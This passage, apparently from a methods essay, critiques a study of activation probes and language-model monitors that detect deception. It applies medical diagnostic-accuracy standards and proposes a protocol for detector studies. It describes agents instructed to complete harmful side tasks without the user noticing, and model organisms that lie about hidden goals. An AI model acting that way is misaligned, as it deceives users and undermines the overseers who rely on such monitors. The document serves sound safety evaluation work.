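The other main tests used SHADE-Arena and a second set of agent tasks. In some runs, the agent's system prompt contained instructions to complete a harmful side task without the user noticing. A language-model judge marked the first step that served the side task. That step and all later ones counted as positive, while earlier steps and all steps of honest runs counted as negative.

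On the largest Qwen model, the best probe caught 73% of the positive steps at a false positive rate of 1%. This was 25 to 28 percentage points more than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large model, caught from the agent's actions.

The probe had an advantage over the monitor because its activations came from a model that had the harmful instruction in its prompt, and the monitor didn't see that prompt. However, about 35% of the negative steps in the first set of tasks also came from runs with the instruction. A probe that recognised only the instruction would have had an AUROC of about 0.83 and caught nothing at a false positive rate of 1%. The actual AUROC was 0.987, so the probe must have responded to something else as well. A stricter test would compare steps before and after the first harmful step within the same runs. That test still wouldn't show how well the probe detects an agent that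 misbehaves without being instructed to.

Increasing the training data from 39,000 transcripts to the full set raised the AUROC of every probe on the three largest models, usually by less than 0.03. With 39,000 transcripts, using all 28 families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. This comparison covers only one set of agent tasks, so the variety of training data could still matter for other kinds of deception.

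### Judging the risk of bias

Medical reviewers have a standard way to look for bias in a study like this. The University of Bristol's *QUADAS-2* is a tool for judging studies of diagnostic accuracy in four domains. Reviewers rate the risk of bias in each domain. For the first three, they also judge whether the study applies to the question they want to answer. Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing risk of bias and applicability*, recommend it for reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. The questions carry over to detectors quite easily:

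| Domain | Question about a medical study | Question about a detector study |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Did the researchers enrol a consecutive or random sample of patients? | Did they draw transcripts at random from the traffic of interest, and keep the unclear ones? |
| Index test | Did they set the threshold in advance and read the test without knowing the diagnosis? | Did they fix the detector, its wording and its threshold before seeing the test labels? |
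| Reference standard | Is the diagnosis likely to be right, and did doctors make it without seeing the test result? | Are the labels likely to be right, and did the labellers work without the detector's scores? |
| Flow and timing | Did everyone get the same reference standard, and does the analysis include everyone? | Did the same procedure label every transcript, and does the analysis include them all? |

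The University of Bristol published a successor, QUADAS-3, in February 2026. Reviewers using it first describe an ideal trial, then judge each accuracy estimate separately instead of giving one verdict on the whole study. Separate judgments suit the FIBS paper because its tests have different weaknesses. The earlier version's domains are still a convenient way to sort those weaknesses.

The clearest selection problem is in a test of political censorship. The researchers asked six models from Chinese developers 90 politically sensitive questions, and a judge scored each answer from 0 (truthful) to 100 (deceptive). The researchers kept only answers that scored above 90 or below 10. On all but the smallest model, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98.

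This filter removes half-truths and heavily hedged answers, which probably makes the probes look better. It discarded between 81% and 92% of each model's answers. The judge rated 69% of Kimi K3's answers as deceptive, but only about 10% of all its answers scored above 90. Two of the probes caught all of these high-scoring answers with no false alarms. Because those answers were only about one in seven of Kimi's deceptive answers, the probes' sensitivity across all the deceptive answers could be anywhere from 15% to 100%.

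The paper prints one of the excluded answers, about Hong Kong's 2019 local elections. The judge gave it a score of 85, and its contrast score was −4.84, compared with −15.93 for a truthful answer to the same question. The probe ranked this pair correctly, but one pair is little evidence of how well it ranks the other excluded answers.

The honest answers in this test also came from only 2 to 22 of the 90 questions, depending on the model. Some topics may get higher probe scores than others whether the answer is honest or deceptive, which could raise or lower the AUROC. Comparing honest and deceptive answers to the same question would remove this effect.

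The agent tests also left out difficult cases. The researchers used 14 of the 26 scenarios in the first set of tasks and dropped most of the others because the harmful steps were hard to label individually. They also dropped side-task runs in which the judge found no harmful step. For Kimi K3, these included 20 runs in which the side task had succeeded, all in one scenario. Misconduct that a judge can't locate may also be hard for a probe to detect, so these exclusions probably raised the measured sensitivity.

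The main concern with the hidden-goal organisms is the reference standard. The researchers kept a lie only if a chain-of-thought monitor was confident that the model was lying, and kept an honest denial only if the monitor did not flag it. Cooney and colleagues had used a similar check. The probe didn't see the reasoning, so the label and the probe used different evidence. But a model that spells out its secret before denying it may also represent the secret more strongly in its activations. If so, the filter kept the easier lies and raised the measured sensitivity. The filter also removed denials by models that may have had no goal in mind, which would have unfairly counted as misses. The results are therefore most reliable for lies that a model reasons about explicitly.

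Another overlap puts the probes at a disadvantage, because Claude Haiku 5.5 both labelled the agents' steps and served as one of the monitors that the probes had to beat. If it made the same mistake in both roles, the monitor's answer would be scored as correct.

The index-test domain covers how a detector's threshold is chosen. In the agent tests, the researchers set each detector's threshold on the same honest and early steps that they used to measure its false positive rate. They set the monitors' thresholds the same way, so the comparison between detectors is reasonably fair. The largest Qwen model had almost 17,000 negative steps in the first set of tasks, so the threshold is unlikely to owe much to chance. But a developer who installs the probe somewhere new won't have those steps. The same threshold might flag far more than 1% of honest work there, and reducing the false alarms would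 mean catching less than 73% of the harmful steps.

A different test in the same paper gives an idea of how much this matters. The researchers found multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then gave it a misleading hint and looked for cases where it argued for the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. For this test, they set the threshold beforehand on honest FIBS transcripts, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%. On the larger models, the probe design that did best in the organism tests flagged 0% to 7% of honest answers and caught 53% to 97% of the lies. On the two models with the fewest active parameters, it and a similar probe flagged 20% to 97% of honest answers.

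Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared three wordings of the follow-up question on the agent tests before choosing one for each set of tasks. On the second set, the chosen wording gave an AUROC up to 0.12 higher than the wording used on the first set. They report the best of four probe designs for each model. On NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra, the simple linear design did best in the first set of tasks, catching 46% of the harmful steps. The two designs they recommend caught 29% and 30%, so someone who followed the recommendation would have got a noticeably worse result than the headline comparison implies.

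### Collecting transcripts before anyone knows the outcome

Most of these problems arise because researchers choose their examples after learning, or deciding, which ones are positive. Pepe and colleagues (2008) proposed a study design for medical tests that avoids this. Researchers collect and store samples, such as blood, from a group of people like those who would take the test in practice, before anyone knows who has the disease. Once the diagnoses are known, they pick cases and controls at random from the group, and laboratory staff test the samples without knowing which is which.

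Staff collected and stored all the samples in the same way, so the cases and controls can't differ merely because they came from different sources, as they did for the early COVID-19 detectors. Blind testing also prevents the diagnosis from influencing how the laboratory reads a borderline result.

An AI company could apply the design to a month of agent sessions. It would save a random sample of them before anyone had looked for misbehaviour. Reviewers would label the sampled sessions without seeing the detector's scores, and a separate team would run the finished detector on them without seeing the labels. Someone from neither group would then match the labels to the scores. The detector shouldn't block anything during the month, because an intervention would change how the session continued and could prevent the misconduct the study is meant to count.

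For a probe, the company would also need the activations. Storing 4,096 numbers from each of six layers, at two bytes per number, takes about 49 kilobytes per token, so 100,000 sessions of 10,000 tokens each would take about 49 terabytes. The company could instead save only the text and compute the activations later, if it kept the exact version of the model.

In medical studies, it makes sense to test only some of the controls when the disease becomes apparent in time and the laboratory test is expensive or uses up stored blood. With transcripts, running the detector takes much less work than finding out whether a session contains deception or misbehaviour, so researchers should score every session and review only a random sample of the unflagged ones.

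### What authors should report

Even a badly designed study is useful if readers can see what went wrong. Medical journals use a checklist called STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy), which has 30 items according to Hall and colleagues. Authors who follow it explain how they found and selected participants, and whether they planned the study before or after collecting the data. They describe the test and the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat them. They say which thresholds they chose in advance, who knew which results, and what they did with unclear or missing ones. They give the full table of test results against diagnoses, with confidence intervals, and a diagram showing how many participants dropped out at each stage.

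STARD-AI, a 2025 extension of STARD, covers tests that use AI. It adds items on the datasets, the AI system and its evaluation, and whether the system works less well for some groups of people. For a deception detector, the dataset items would include which model wrote each transcript, under what prompt, and who or what labelled it. Authors could report results separately for different models, languages and kinds of task instead of for groups of people.

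The FIBS paper already gives much of this information. Its appendices list the candidates lost at each filter, the share of censorship answers the researchers did not use, and the runs they excluded. Without those counts, readers could not work out that one headline figure is based on about a seventh of a model's deceptive answers.

Reporting the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm would also help. Honest runs on the largest Qwen model averaged about 31 steps in the first set of tasks and 78 in the second. If 1% of honest steps raised a false alarm, independently of one another, 27% of honest runs in the first set and 54% in the second would have at least one. False alarms may cluster in a few runs, which would make these shares lower.

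### A protocol for a detector study

The following order puts each decision before the data that could bias it:

1. Define the target condition and the decision that the detector will inform, since a detector of false statements will miss misleading true ones.
2. Build the training data so that honest and deceptive examples share the same models, prompts, topics and lengths, because a classifier will use any difference that predicts the label.
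3. Leave out whole datasets and whole kinds of deception during development, because a random split preserves the shortcuts.
4. Freeze the detector, the wording of any follow-up question, the threshold and the plan of analysis, since choosing the best of several versions on the test data inflates the result.
5. Draw the test transcripts at random from the traffic that the detector will monitor, before anyone has looked for misconduct, so that the mix of easy and hard cases is realistic.
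6. Score every transcript and keep the scores from the reviewers, because a high score could influence a doubtful label.
7. Review the flagged transcripts and a random sample of the unflagged ones, since only the second group shows what the detector misses.
8. Label all the reviewed transcripts by the same procedure, using some evidence that the detector doesn't read, so that shared mistakes don't count as successes.
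9. Have a second reviewer label a random subset independently, because disagreements give a rough idea of how many labels are wrong.
10. Compare honest transcripts from different models, prompts and settings, since a sound detector should find no difference between them.
11. Keep the unclear cases and report the results with and without them, because leaving them out usually flatters the detector.
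12. Report sensitivity for each kind of deception and false alarms for each session, next to the result of simply asking the model, so that readers can judge whether the detector is worth using.
13. Repeat the test when the model changes, because the new model may represent deception differently.

Few studies would have the resources for all thirteen steps. But steps 4, 6, 10 and 11 require very few, and a laboratory with only an artificial test set can still follow them.

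### Rare cases, slow reviews and private data

The rarity of deception adds the most work. To estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points, researchers need around 61 confirmed cases of deception. If one session in 1,000 is deceptive, a random sample would need about 61,000 sessions to include that many. Reviewing all of them at ten minutes each would take about 10,000 hours. Reviewing only a sample of the unflagged sessions takes much less time but gives a less precise estimate.

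When a disease is rare, medical researchers sometimes settle for a case-control study. A detector study can do the equivalent by planting deceptive sessions, for example from model organisms, in the real traffic before the reviewers and the detector see it. The study should report results for the planted sessions separately, because they may be easier to detect than real ones. Measuring the false positive rate does not require finding rare cases. If the rate is 1%, a random sample of 10,000 honest sessions would measure it to within 0.2 percentage points.

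Language models can do much of the reviewing, but good labels need more evidence and therefore more compute. Hollinsworth and colleagues checked the labels that the judge had given their agents' steps after seeing each step alone. From a representative sample, they took 40 steps on which different versions of the judging disagreed, and asked a stronger model to decide each case using the full transcript and the agent's reasoning. The original labels matched the stronger model's decisions on 9 of the 40 steps. When the original judge could also see the agent's reasoning for the step, its labels matched on 22. Disputed steps were rare, so the effect on the overall results was probably small, but subtle misconduct is likely to produce more of them.

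The remaining obstacle is access. AI companies hold the real transcripts, which contain users' private information, and outside researchers can't run a probe on a model without its weights. A company could run an outsider's frozen detector on its own systems and publish only the counts, perhaps starting with sessions from employees who agree. Four of the 14 artificial scenarios in the first set of agent tasks are also unpublished, so a model is less likely to have seen them in training, but other researchers can't check what they contain.
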